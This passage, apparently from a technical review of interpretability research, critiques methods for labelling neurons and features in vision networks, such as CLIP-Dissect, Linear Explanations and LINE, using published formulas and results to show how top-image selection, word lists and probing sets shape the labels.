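where *r(x)* is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 if not, and *L(x)* is its loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. The subscript ~*k* marks the same quantity with the channel at zero. The impact is positive if the channel helps with that image and negative if it does harm.

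They then rank the images from the highest activation to the lowest, and calculate how much of the channel's total impact falls on the top fraction β of the *n* images:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

If every image mattered equally, this share would simply be β. The table gives the average over channels.

| Top images | Share of all images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all layers |
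|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 15 images that MILAN uses account for about 0.26% of a channel's effect on the network, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for about 1.5%. Even the top tenth of the images accounts for less than a third of the effect.

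Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as distributed quite evenly across all inputs. This is fair for the first layer but less so for the last block, where the top tenth of the images accounts for almost 40% of the impact. Across all layers, an image in the top 15 has on average nearly nine times the impact of an ordinary image, but there are so few of these images that their combined impact is very small.

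The experiment is good evidence that ordinary activations affect the output, but weaker evidence that they mean something a label could describe, because zero is not a neutral value. If a channel had an activation of 0.45 on every image, setting it to zero would disturb the network on all of them, and the top tenth would account for roughly a tenth of the impact, even though the channel's activation carries no information about the image. Real channels probably also have some of this constant background. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would mostly remove the problem, and Oikarinen and Weng use the average as the baseline in another test in the same paper.

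The measure could also understate how much the top images matter. A snow channel is likely to respond strongly to a very typical photo of a snowmobile, but many other channels probably support the same answer, so removing any one channel changes little. And because the formula adds up absolute values, tiny helpful and harmful changes on thousands of ordinary images don't cancel out.

### Two neurons with different lower ranges

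Oikarinen and Weng divided a neuron's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal steps and plotted the classes of the images in each step to see what the neuron responds to at ordinary activations. They show the results for two neurons in the last block of the ResNet-50.

Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level. A label based on its top images could easily name just one kind and so be too narrow. A broader word, such as "birds", would be enough to correct it.

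Neuron 136 responds most strongly to images of snow and skiing, and more weakly to images of dog-like animals. The older methods gave it labels that described the snow but not the animals. No broader word covers both, so Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the neuron has two distinct roles.

They may be right, but a simpler explanation is possible. ImageNet gives each photo one class, so a photo of a husky standing in snow counts as a dog in this chart. If huskies and similar breeds often appear in snow, a neuron that responds only to snow would respond weakly to those photos, because the dog covers part of the snow, and would look like a dog neuron at lower activations. Measuring the neuron's response to the same breeds indoors would show which explanation is right. Weaker responses give more evidence about a unit, but that evidence can still include co-occurring features.

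### A separate label for each range

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) apply Compositional Explanations, the search for formulas such as "cat OR dog", to a unit's whole range of activations instead of only the highest. They collect the unit's nonzero activations across all positions in a set of annotated images and use k-means to sort them by value into five groups. The smallest and largest values in each group become the limits of a range. For each range, they search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest overlap with the positions whose activations fall within it.

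Five plain beam searches per unit would have been very slow. La Rosa and colleagues therefore use the size and outline of the concept regions to estimate the best overlap each formula could reach, and calculate the exact overlap only for the promising formulas. In a test on the top range, they calculated it for 129 formulas per unit instead of about 40,000. They used five ranges because more ranges mostly repeated the same labels.

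The lowest ranges often got labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few labels came up for many units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got such labels for every range. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search produces when activations have no pattern it can describe. They call such activations *unspecialized*. The table shows how common they were among 128 randomly chosen units from each network.

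| Range | Unspecialized, ResNet-18 | Unspecialized, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

The networks differ because the ResNet-18 layer sets all negative values to zero and the DenseNet-161 layer doesn't. In both, the unspecialized activations are the ones near zero. This partly justifies labeling ResNet-18 units from only their strongest responses, because ignoring the weakest ones seems to lose little that anyone could name. But the three highest activation ranges nearly all got specific labels, and the responses usually used for labeling cover only part of the highest range.

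The DenseNet-161 result is a bigger problem for methods that use top images. The network's lowest activation range contains the strongly negative activations, and these got specific labels about as often as the strongly positive ones. Labels based only on the highest activations leave out what these units respond to at the negative end.

In another test, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network changed its prediction. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They take this as evidence that the network uses the full range of activations. However, masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, about as many as masking a whole middle range, which very likely covers far more positions. Masking the lowest range also had a clear effect,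 although that range almost never had a specific label. This supports the suspicion that masking partly measures the effect of losing a meaningless background.

The second pattern they report is *progressive specialization*. In layers without negative values, lower activations tended to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, while higher ones tended to match more specific objects. For example, unit 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rises. Lower activations also tended to surround the object that produced the highest ones.

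That last observation suggests a less interesting explanation for some of these cases. A late layer produces a coarse grid of responses, which the method enlarges to the size of the image. If the enlargement blends neighbouring values, a strong response to a tower will have a ring of weaker values around it, and much of that ring will fall on sky. The search could then return "sky" for a lower range even if the unit doesn't respond to sky. Testing the unit on a photo of empty sky would show whether it does.

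Other units had unrelated labels in different activation ranges; unit 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. The increase is too large to dismiss, but five formulas give many more chances than one for two concepts to seem unrelated. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that the judgement is subjective.

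*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides some independent evidence, from a language model, that different activation ranges can carry different concepts. It describes experiments that mask only the range associated with one class of text. In a table of seven classes, accuracy fell by 24 to 96 percentage points on the targeted class and by 13 to 28 on the other classes. The difference was very large for most classes, but for one it was only 35 points against 26, so the ranges don't separate concepts cleanly.

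The average overlap score of these range labels can overstate their improvement over ordinary Compositional Explanations, because the lowest range raises it. On the ResNet-18, the average was 0.15 over the five ranges, against 0.08 for the ordinary method. The lowest range, which nearly always has a default label, scored 0.27, while the highest scored 0.09. Overlap is easiest to get where the unit is weakly active over large areas and the label also covers large areas.

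La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found the same pattern when they replaced the human annotations with regions drawn by a segmentation model. Across 512 neurons, the average overlap was 0.212 in the lowest range and 0.079 in the highest, compared with 0.219 and 0.070 with human annotations. The main advantage of their version is that users can choose their own concepts.

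### One weighted sum for all activations

Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, gives each unit a single label that can contain several weighted concepts. Concepts that activate the unit strongly get larger weights than those that activate it moderately, so the method doesn't need to divide the activation range into intervals.

The method starts with a table *P* that has a row for each concept and a column for each image. Each entry is the probability that the image contains the concept. One version takes these values from the class names in a labelled dataset, including broader categories such as "crustacean". The other estimates them with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, for 8,438 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng first use labelled photos to adjust SigLIP's scores so that they behave like probabilities.

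The second step looks for weights *w* that predict the unit's activations *q* from this table:

$$\min_w\ \lVert w^\top P - q^\top \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\eta}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 + \eta \lVert w \rVert_1\right)$$

The first term is the squared error over all the images used for fitting, not only the top ones. The second term penalises large weights, and with η at 0.99 it pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

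This usually still leaves too many concepts for a readable label, so the third step is a greedy search. It starts with an empty label and takes the ten concepts with the largest weights. It tries adding each one, fitting a small model without the penalty each time, and keeps the concept that gives the highest correlation on a separate set of images. It adds more concepts in the same way until the label has ten, or until no addition raises the correlation by more than 0.02.

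For one neuron in the last block of the ResNet-50, the version with class names gave this label:

$$2.45 \times \text{decapod crustacean} + 1.30 \times \text{wind instrument} + 0.47$$

Decapod crustaceans include lobsters and crabs. The last number is presumably the activation to expect when an image contains neither a decapod nor an instrument. A photo that certainly shows a lobster and no instrument would have a predicted activation of 2.92, and a photo of a clarinet would have one of 1.77.

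CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "lobster", Network Dissection "hand" and MILAN "human hands". People hold both lobsters and clarinets in their hands, so a hand could in principle be the common cause of the responses. The SigLIP version, whose concept list also draws on Broden's labels, gave "seafood", "crustacean" and "wind instrument". These labels are evidence against hands as the cause, though SigLIP may fail to detect a small hand in a photo of a large lobster.

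A label fitted to all images is fitted mostly to ordinary ones, so it can underestimate the strongest responses. In this example, the label's highest possible prediction is 4.22, for a photo with both a lobster and an instrument, but the neuron's real activations go above 6. Each weight is also an average, so a weight of 1.30 for wind instruments could mean that all of them activate the neuron moderately, or that clarinets activate it strongly and trumpets not at all.

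Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on images they had not used for fitting. They used a different SigLIP model to estimate the extent to which each concept was present, calculated predicted activations from these estimates, and correlated them with the real activations.

| Method | ResNet-50, objects | ResNet-18, scenes | ViT-B/16, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 | n/a |
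| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.16 | n/a |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Linear Explanations, class names | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The SigLIP version has some advantage because a related model scores the labels. When Oikarinen and Weng scored the labels with a CLIP model instead, the SigLIP version's result on the ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, but CLIP-Dissect's also fell, to 0.17. So the gap is real, but a bit smaller than the table suggests.

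They also replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network. A score of 1 means no disturbance, and 0 means the label does no better than using the neuron's average activation for every image. On the ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.022. So even the best of these labels captures only a small part of what the neuron contributes to the network.

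Oikarinen and Weng think that better labels and better scoring models would help, but that much of the shortfall comes from neurons that have no short description. They cite 2023 experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people could often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations but had much more difficulty with a larger part of the range. If they are right, methods describe only the strongest responses partly because those are the only ones they can describe well.

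### The cost of longer labels

The linear labels for the ResNet-50 contain between four and five concepts on average, so some of their advantage comes from length alone. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also limited the method to one concept, which makes it possible to separate the effect of length from the rest of the advantage.

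| Label | Concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear Explanations, class names | 1 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 4.7 and 1.8 on average | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On the ResNet-50, a single concept already achieves about two thirds of the full label's score. On the vision transformer it achieves 85%, and there the full labels rarely need more than two concepts anyway. Fitting a label to all activations therefore seems useful even without making it longer, though the evidence is mixed for the ResNet-50, where the version with class names did slightly worse than CLIP-Dissect. (The one-concept SigLIP labels also had the highest average correlation of the five methods tested when people marked which images contained each concept.)

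Clustered Compositional Explanations did much worse in the same comparison. With five formulas of three concepts each, it scored 0.15 on the ResNet-50, barely above the 0.14 for a single formula that covers only the top range. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the cause is Broden, which lacks the animal species that late neurons in such a network respond to. The result is thus a poor test of splitting the range, and the method might do better on a network trained on scenes. Still, a correlation of 0.15 is too low to justify reading 15 concepts for one neuron.

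Longer labels are also more expensive to check, because someone has to find out whether each concept is present in each test image. And a list of nouns can hide what they have in common. For one randomly chosen neuron in the ResNet-50, the SigLIP version gave

$$5.03 \times \text{ocarina} + 2.77 \times \text{birdhouse} + 2.28 \times \text{rodent} + 1.98 \times \text{harmonica} + 0.52$$

An ocarina has finger holes, a birdhouse has a round entrance and a mouse has small dark eyes, so this neuron may be less mixed than it looks. MILAN's label for it, based on only 15 images, is "animals and things with black dots". If that label is right, the neuron has one meaning, and MILAN produced the better description from far less evidence because it wasn't limited to a list of nouns. Testing the neuron on drawings of plain black dots would be an easy way to check.

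Other neurons seem to need a label that lists separate concepts. One neuron in a larger vision transformer responds to military ships and aircraft and also to bald eagles. A label that lists both concepts makes it clear what to test, though there may be a common theme here too, perhaps American military imagery.

A weighted sum also can't express a condition. If a unit responds only to cats in cartons, the method can only give some weight to "cat" and some to "carton", which wrongly predicts a moderate response to either one alone. A formula with AND would describe this unit correctly. Oikarinen and Weng accept this limit because their method is fast, taking about four seconds per neuron, and doesn't have to reduce activations to on or off.

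### Do sparse autoencoder features need more than their top images?

All of this evidence from vision models concerns ordinary neurons and channels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on large language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because each feature is closer to having a single meaning, so its top images may be enough to describe it. Many researchers work as if this were true, since the usual way to label such a feature, as Ferrando and colleagues note, is to show a model the feature's top-activating images.

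Describing only the strongest responses can be defended for sparse autoencoders, because training forces most features to be inactive most of the time, which should leave fewer moderate responses to explain. But this argument is weaker when one counts images instead of patches. In the sparsest autoencoders in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, each patch activates 100 of 12,288 features. A photo has around 200 patches in a common design, so a feature is active in one or two patches per photo on average. Most features will therefore have weak responses in many images, and someone has to decide whether those responses mean anything.

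The published evidence in favour is mostly indirect. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger and sparser autoencoders produce more features with high monosemanticity scores. However, the score compares pairs of images and weights each pair by the product of their activations, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Two images at full activation therefore count 25 times as much as two at 0.2. A feature could get an excellent score if the images that activate it most strongly share a clear theme, even if those that activate it weakly show something unrelated. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which proposes new ways to train sparse autoencoders on image models, uses this score as its main measure of interpretability.

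*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) has more direct evidence, but from a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In an automated rating, the activations of randomly chosen features were significantly more specific than those of neurons in the layer before. In a manual check of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts, and the features were much easier to interpret. This makes it more plausible that a few strong examples can describe a feature, but it doesn't show that they can in an image model, where a weak response may come from a similar texture or colour.

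The strongest evidence against the reply is that labels based on five top images each performed poorly in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. However, half of the test images came from the same top ten and the rest were random, so the experiment did not deliberately sample the middle of the range. The low scores suggest that a label based on a few top images can fail even on other top images. Many of the labels used generic words, which would explain some of the low scores.

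None of these studies measured how well a label from top images predicts a vision feature's moderate activations. Linear Explanations could measure this without any changes, because Oikarinen and Weng designed it for any unit that gives one number per image. Top images would be enough to label those features if the greedy search usually stopped after one concept with a high correlation, and that concept matched the label from the top images.

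## Labels that come from the word list or the image set

A matching method has to give every unit a word from its list, even if the unit responds to nothing on the list. It picks the word with the highest score, which can be a poor match even when the list has 20,000 words. The label may therefore depend as much on the words and images that the researchers supplied as on the unit.

### How CLIP-Dissect scores a word

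CLIP turns each image in the probing set and each word in the vocabulary into a vector. The inner product of the two vectors, *Pᵢₜ*, measures how well word *t* fits image *xᵢ*. In CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng convert these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(t \mid x_i) = \frac{e^{10 P_{it}}}{\sum_{s} e^{10 P_{is}}}$$

The sum runs over every word *s* in the vocabulary, so the probabilities for one image add up to 1 even if no word fits it. Adding a word to the list changes the probabilities of all the others.

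The method then ranks the images by the unit's activation and gives each one a weight *rₖ(xᵢ)*, which stands for the chance that the image really shows what unit *k* responds to. The weight falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the 100th, and is 0 for the rest. The fit between word *t* and unit *k* is

$$F_k(t) = \prod_i \big[1 + r_k(x_i)\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\big]$$

An image with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. If a word has a probability of almost 0 for the top image, the factor is 0.002 instead of 0, so a single unsuitable image can't rule out the word completely.

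The last step compares this fit with the word's average fit over all the units *C* in the same layer:

$$\text{score}_k(t) = \log F_k(t) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} F_j(t)\Big)$$

This comparison penalizes words that suit almost any image, such as "photo". But it also lets a word that fits a unit poorly become its label if the word fits the other units even worse. Suppose "lawn" has a fit of 0.3 for a unit and an average of 0.2 across the layer, while "koto", a Japanese string instrument, has a fit of 0.02 and an average of 0.01. The fit of "lawn" is 15 times higher, but "koto" becomes the label because its fit is twice its average, compared with 1.5 times for "lawn".

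The full rule is still far more accurate than plain cosine similarity between the activations and CLIP's scores. In the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for one ImageNet class, the full rule picked the correct class name out of 1,000 for 95% of neurons, while cosine similarity did so for 16%. Oikarinen and Weng think cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

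### Wrong words from long lists

"Koto" is a real example of a wrong label, and "miniature schnauzer", a breed of dog, is another. The images that most activate unit 966 in a ResNet-101 show green courts. Bouanani and colleagues labelled this unit using CLIP-Dissect and a long list of class names and phrases from a vision-language model. CLIP-Dissect selected "miniature schnauzer", but pictures generated from that label left the unit almost completely inactive. The list also contained "miniature golf", and pictures of that produced 21% of the unit's highest activation, so a missing word can't explain the error.

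When Bouanani and colleagues replaced the added phrases with a new set, CLIP-Dissect changed its label to "koto", which did no better. The new set included "green court", which reached 23%. Both wrong labels look like ordinary class names that were on the list each time, so the new phrases may have changed the chosen label just by changing the probabilities of the other words.

Comparison with other units in the layer can't fully explain such errors, because SemanticLens makes no such comparison and still labelled the same unit "distinct tail" with one list and "characteristic tail" with the other. Long lists also contain misleading near-matches, such as "elephant tree", which CSP assigned to a feature that responds to elephants.

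Some units may have no good label. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 that CLIP-Dissect labelled "music", but neither MILAN nor human annotators could find a clear theme for it. Another neuron in that layer responds to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed because it is bad at detecting backgrounds.

### A vocabulary that doesn't suit the layer

Network Dissection's word list, by contrast, is too short for some networks. The list comes from Broden, which lacks the names of most ImageNet classes. Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar in meaning the labels for the final layer of the ResNet-50 were to the true class names, with 1 as a perfect match.

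| Method | Probing set | Vocabulary | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 English words | 0.39 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 English words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The last three rows use the same method and photos, so the vocabulary alone accounts for the rise from 0.42 to 0.97. The choice of words matters more than their number, since a list of 3,000 common English words did no better than Broden's 1,197 labels. But for a hidden layer, nobody knows in advance which words the list should contain.

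A label can be wrong even when the correct word is in the vocabulary. For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, 267 of the 365 class names appear in Broden. Network Dissection found the correct name for 44% of the neurons for those classes, and CLIP-Dissect found it for 58% with the same images and words.

Labels from an unsuitable list are also less useful for explaining decisions. For each ImageNet photo, Oikarinen and Weng took the hidden neuron that contributed most to the ResNet-50's answer and tried to guess that answer from the neuron's label. They guessed correctly for 10.3% of photos with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4% with Network Dissection's. Neither figure could be very high, because the neuron often represents something other than the class.

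### Changing the probing images

The choice of images can matter as much as the choice of words. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the same final-layer neurons with four probing sets, using the same 1,000 class names each time.

| Probing set | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 95.4% |

With CIFAR-100 as the image set, more than half of the labels were wrong. It has pictures in 100 everyday classes, but it lacks most ImageNet classes and its pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so missing subjects and low resolution could both be responsible. Adding Broden to the ImageNet photos made almost no difference, which suggests that extra images do little harm if the set also includes the right ones.

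These neurons are unusually easy to label with the ImageNet photos, because the validation set has 50 examples of exactly what each one is trained to recognise. A hidden neuron may respond to something that no standard image set covers well.

However, CLIP-Dissect can sometimes find the right label without any images of the thing it names. CIFAR-100 contains no birds or dogs, yet the method correctly labelled the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. It named the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons (37%) and the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons (39%). These rates aren't far below the 46% for all neurons.

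This probably works because the score is relative. For both the ResNet-50 and CLIP, a long-necked dinosaur is a bit more like a heron than most pictures are. "Little blue heron" can therefore score highest even though it fits poorly. Relative scoring can also produce a label like "koto" when no word on the list is right.

Oikarinen and Weng point out that Network Dissection could never identify a concept that is missing from the images, because its overlap is always zero. A captioning method is also unlikely to produce "heron" from an image of a dolphin. But anyone who checked the heron labels against the top-activating images would probably reject them, and nothing in those images would show which of the bird labels were correct.

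### Testing labels with a web search

One way to test whether a label came from the unit or the list is to collect new images of what it names. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, did this for a layer of 64 neurons in a ResNet they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets. They searched Google Images for each label, downloaded up to about 200 pictures, and ran most of them through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron.

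They compared three ways of producing labels. Their own method, Concept Induction, uses logical reasoning instead of a neural network. For each neuron, it takes one group of photos that produce at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation and another group that produce at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every photo. The method links these objects to a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia, then looks for one category or a pair of categories that covers the first group and excludes the second. The other two methods were CLIP-Dissect, with its usual list of 20,000 words, and GPT-4, which received the lists of objects for both groups.

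For neuron 16, the three methods gave very different labels.

| Method | Label | Pictures of the label that activated the neuron | Other pictures that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | mountain, bushes | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | urban landscape | 73.9% | 28.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | bathroom | 2.0% | 31.7% |

"Bathroom" is worse than a random label here, because bathrooms are among the things least likely to activate the neuron. CLIP-Dissect also labelled neuron 31 "mississauga", the name of a Canadian city, and gave seven neurons the label "restaurants". Six of those seven activated less often on restaurant pictures than on other pictures.

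The next table shows the results for all the neurons that the pictures could activate. The last column is the number of labels, based on the published percentages, whose own pictures activated the neuron less often than the other pictures did.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels | Labels that did worse than other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 | 11 of 50 |
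| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 4 of 50 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 31 of 48 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction did best, mainly because it produced the largest number of distinct confirmed labels. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for more neurons, but it often repeated broad ones such as "street scene" and "living room".

CLIP-Dissect's result is suspiciously bad. Even with random labels, pictures matching a neuron's label should activate it more than other pictures about half the time, but they did so for only 17 of 48 neurons. The probing set may be part of the reason. Concept Induction used just 1,370 photos, and if CLIP-Dissect used the same ones, its top 100 images were 7% of the set. Many of those 100 would hardly have activated a neuron that is rarely active. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small image sets than about CLIP-Dissect in general.

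The test is also easier to pass than its description suggests. Dalal and colleagues say a neuron is activated when it reaches 80% of its highest activation, but their figures fit only if any activation above zero counts. They report that 56% of the other pictures activated neuron 3. Under the 80% rule, the median activation for those pictures would therefore be at least 80% of the maximum, but it was 0.35, compared with 2.50 for pictures of the label.

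The test also leaves out how often other pictures activate the neuron. "Central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, passed because 96% of its pictures activated neuron 43, although 85% of the other pictures did too. Dalal and colleagues then used held-out pictures to check whether activations were higher for the label than for everything else. This second test, which doesn't require a large difference, rejected only one of Concept Induction's 20 labels, two of GPT-4's 27 and none of CLIP-Dissect's eight.

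Even the comparison with other pictures depends on which pictures are used. CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 both labelled neuron 49 "bedroom", and in each case about 96% of bedroom pictures activated it. The rate for other pictures was 56% for CLIP-Dissect but 36% for GPT-4, because the other pictures were those for each method's remaining labels. CLIP-Dissect's remaining labels included "bed", "dresser" and "room", and many of the pictures for those labels probably showed bedrooms.

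Concept Induction has to pick something too, and its own score gives no warning when the choice is bad. The score, called coverage, is the share of photos that a label puts in the correct group:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{activating photos it fits} + \text{inactive photos it excludes}}{\text{all photos in both groups}}$$

Neuron 6 was labeled "dishcloth, toaster" with a coverage of 0.999, but only 16% of the pictures for that label activated it, compared with 39% of other pictures. Every label for these neurons had a coverage of at least 0.96. High coverage is easy to get when inactive photos far outnumber activating ones. With 10 activating photos and 990 inactive ones, a label that fits no photo would have a coverage of 0.99.

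### Captioning models have habits too

Captioning methods are not restricted to a fixed list of labels, but a captioning model tends to use the kinds of words it learned in training. Oikarinen and Weng tried a version of MILAN trained only on descriptions of neurons from scene-recognition networks. It had more trouble with concepts such as spiders in a network trained on ImageNet. A version trained only on ImageNet neurons labelled a bus neuron in a scene network "vehicles".

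Newer general models still have this problem with specialised images. Bouanani and colleagues found that the vision-language models from their earlier experiments tended to write generic, non-medical phrases when labelling a skin-image model. They switched to GPT-5.2, which produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks".

Better phrases don't guarantee better labels, because a matching method still has to choose among them. Bouanani and colleagues expanded the basic list of candidates with phrases that GPT-5.2 had written from top-activating images. SemanticLens then chose a new phrase for 53 of the 64 features, but its average correlation score fell from 0.183 to 0.160. CLIP-Dissect chose new phrases for 55 features, and its score rose slightly, from 0.215 to 0.228. Both changes are within the margin of error, so the new phrases had no clear effect on label quality.

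### Proposing new phrases and drawing them

Zaigrajew and colleagues designed LINE to find labels beyond a fixed list. It found the label "weightlifting" by testing phrases on generated pictures. On average, 25% of the winning labels were phrases that weren't on the starting list of ImageNet class names. To measure the benefit, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the full search with the best label from the starting list alone. The first score in the table comes from generated images, where 0.5 is chance, and the second is the correlation over real photos.

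| Network | Generated images, list only | Generated images, full search | Correlation, list only | Correlation, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, objects | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-50, objects | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
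| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

The search improves the first score for every network, but LINE optimises something close to that score, and the test uses the same image generator. The correlations, which are more informative, rise for the two networks trained on scenes, where a list of object names is a poor match, and fall slightly for three of the other four. The differences are small, but they suggest that searching for new phrases helps mostly when the list is unsuitable.

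The starting list still matters a lot. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only a random 10% of it, the share of new phrases among the winning labels rose to as much as 58%. The first score fell by 0.06 at most. But on the ResNet-50 trained on objects, the average activation on generated images fell from 5.6 to 3.7 standard deviations above the average for ordinary photos. The search found reasonable substitutes for the missing words, but they activated the neurons much less.

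If no word on the list is related to the unit, the search may never get close to an accurate label. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a feature in a variant of ResNet-50 that LINE labelled "graduation attire", although pictures of graduation attire activated it rather weakly. They suggest that the starting words were unrelated to the feature, so the language model had no useful words to work from, and that the feature may also be hard to describe.

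In the same experiment, LINE gave the label "sulphur-crested cockatoo" to a feature that the network uses to recognise daisies. DEXTER, a method that adjusts the wording of a prompt to activate a feature, labelled it "flower". The cockatoo is white with a yellow crest and a daisy is white with a yellow centre, so the feature may respond to those two colours together. If so, LINE's label came from ImageNet's many bird classes, and "white and yellow" would have been better. Pictures of eggs or road markings in those colours could test this.

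LINE can also reject a good phrase because the image generator can't draw it. For neuron 1255, the language model proposed "weighted axis", which scored only 0.16. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that with such abstract phrases, the lighting and camera angle in the prompt often affected the picture more than the phrase did. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron doesn't respond to the concept or that the pictures didn't show it. LINE keeps all its pictures, so a person can check which is true, but this is harder in specialised fields. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that suitable language models and image generators may not exist for medical or satellite images.

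### Leaving units without a label

A simpler correction is to give no label when the best score is too low. Oikarinen and Weng based a cut-off for CLIP-Dissect on ratings of 500 neurons. Two people rated whether each label matched the neuron's ten top-activating images, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The average rating was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off score of 0.16, the lowest that raised the average rating of the remaining neurons to 0.75.

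This cut-off leaves about 22% of the neurons in a ResNet-50 and 30% of those in a ResNet-18 without a label. Many of the rejected labels were probably acceptable, since their average rating was 0.53, and some bad labels must have passed. Because the ratings cover only the top images, the cut-off does not guard against labels that are too broad.

A fixed cut-off also doesn't transfer well to other settings, because CLIP-Dissect's scores depend on the vocabulary and the probing set. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) therefore used each layer's average score as the cut-off when labelling four vision transformers. On average, this kept 309 to 331 of the 768 units per layer and left more than half unlabelled.

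Setting the cut-off at the average score makes layers easy to compare, but it can't show that a whole layer is hard to label. Some units always score above the average, even if every label in the layer is poor. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide differences in how interpretable layers and models are. DINOv2 scored higher than the other models they studied and would have kept more labels with a fixed cut-off.

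The units that passed the filter had 1,450 different words as labels, including odd ones such as "firefox", "slashdot", "itinerary" and "aaa". Dorszewski and colleagues sorted 204 of these words into names, abstract words and unknown words. Each group accounted for less than 5% of the labelled units in any layer, so the filter kept such labels fairly rare.

A better cut-off might come from shuffling a unit's activations among the images and running CLIP-Dissect on the result. The best word's score would show how high a label can score by chance with that vocabulary and probing set. If the unit's real label scores no higher, it should probably be left out.

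### Publishing an error margin

Researchers can also keep a doubtful label and publish a warning with it. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, calculate what share of images without the labelled concept activate the neuron, at several activation thresholds. For the "central reservation" neuron, the share is 85% for any activation above zero, 58% above a fifth of its highest recorded activation, 20% above two fifths and 3% above three fifths. Weak activation is therefore almost no evidence that a photo shows a central reservation.

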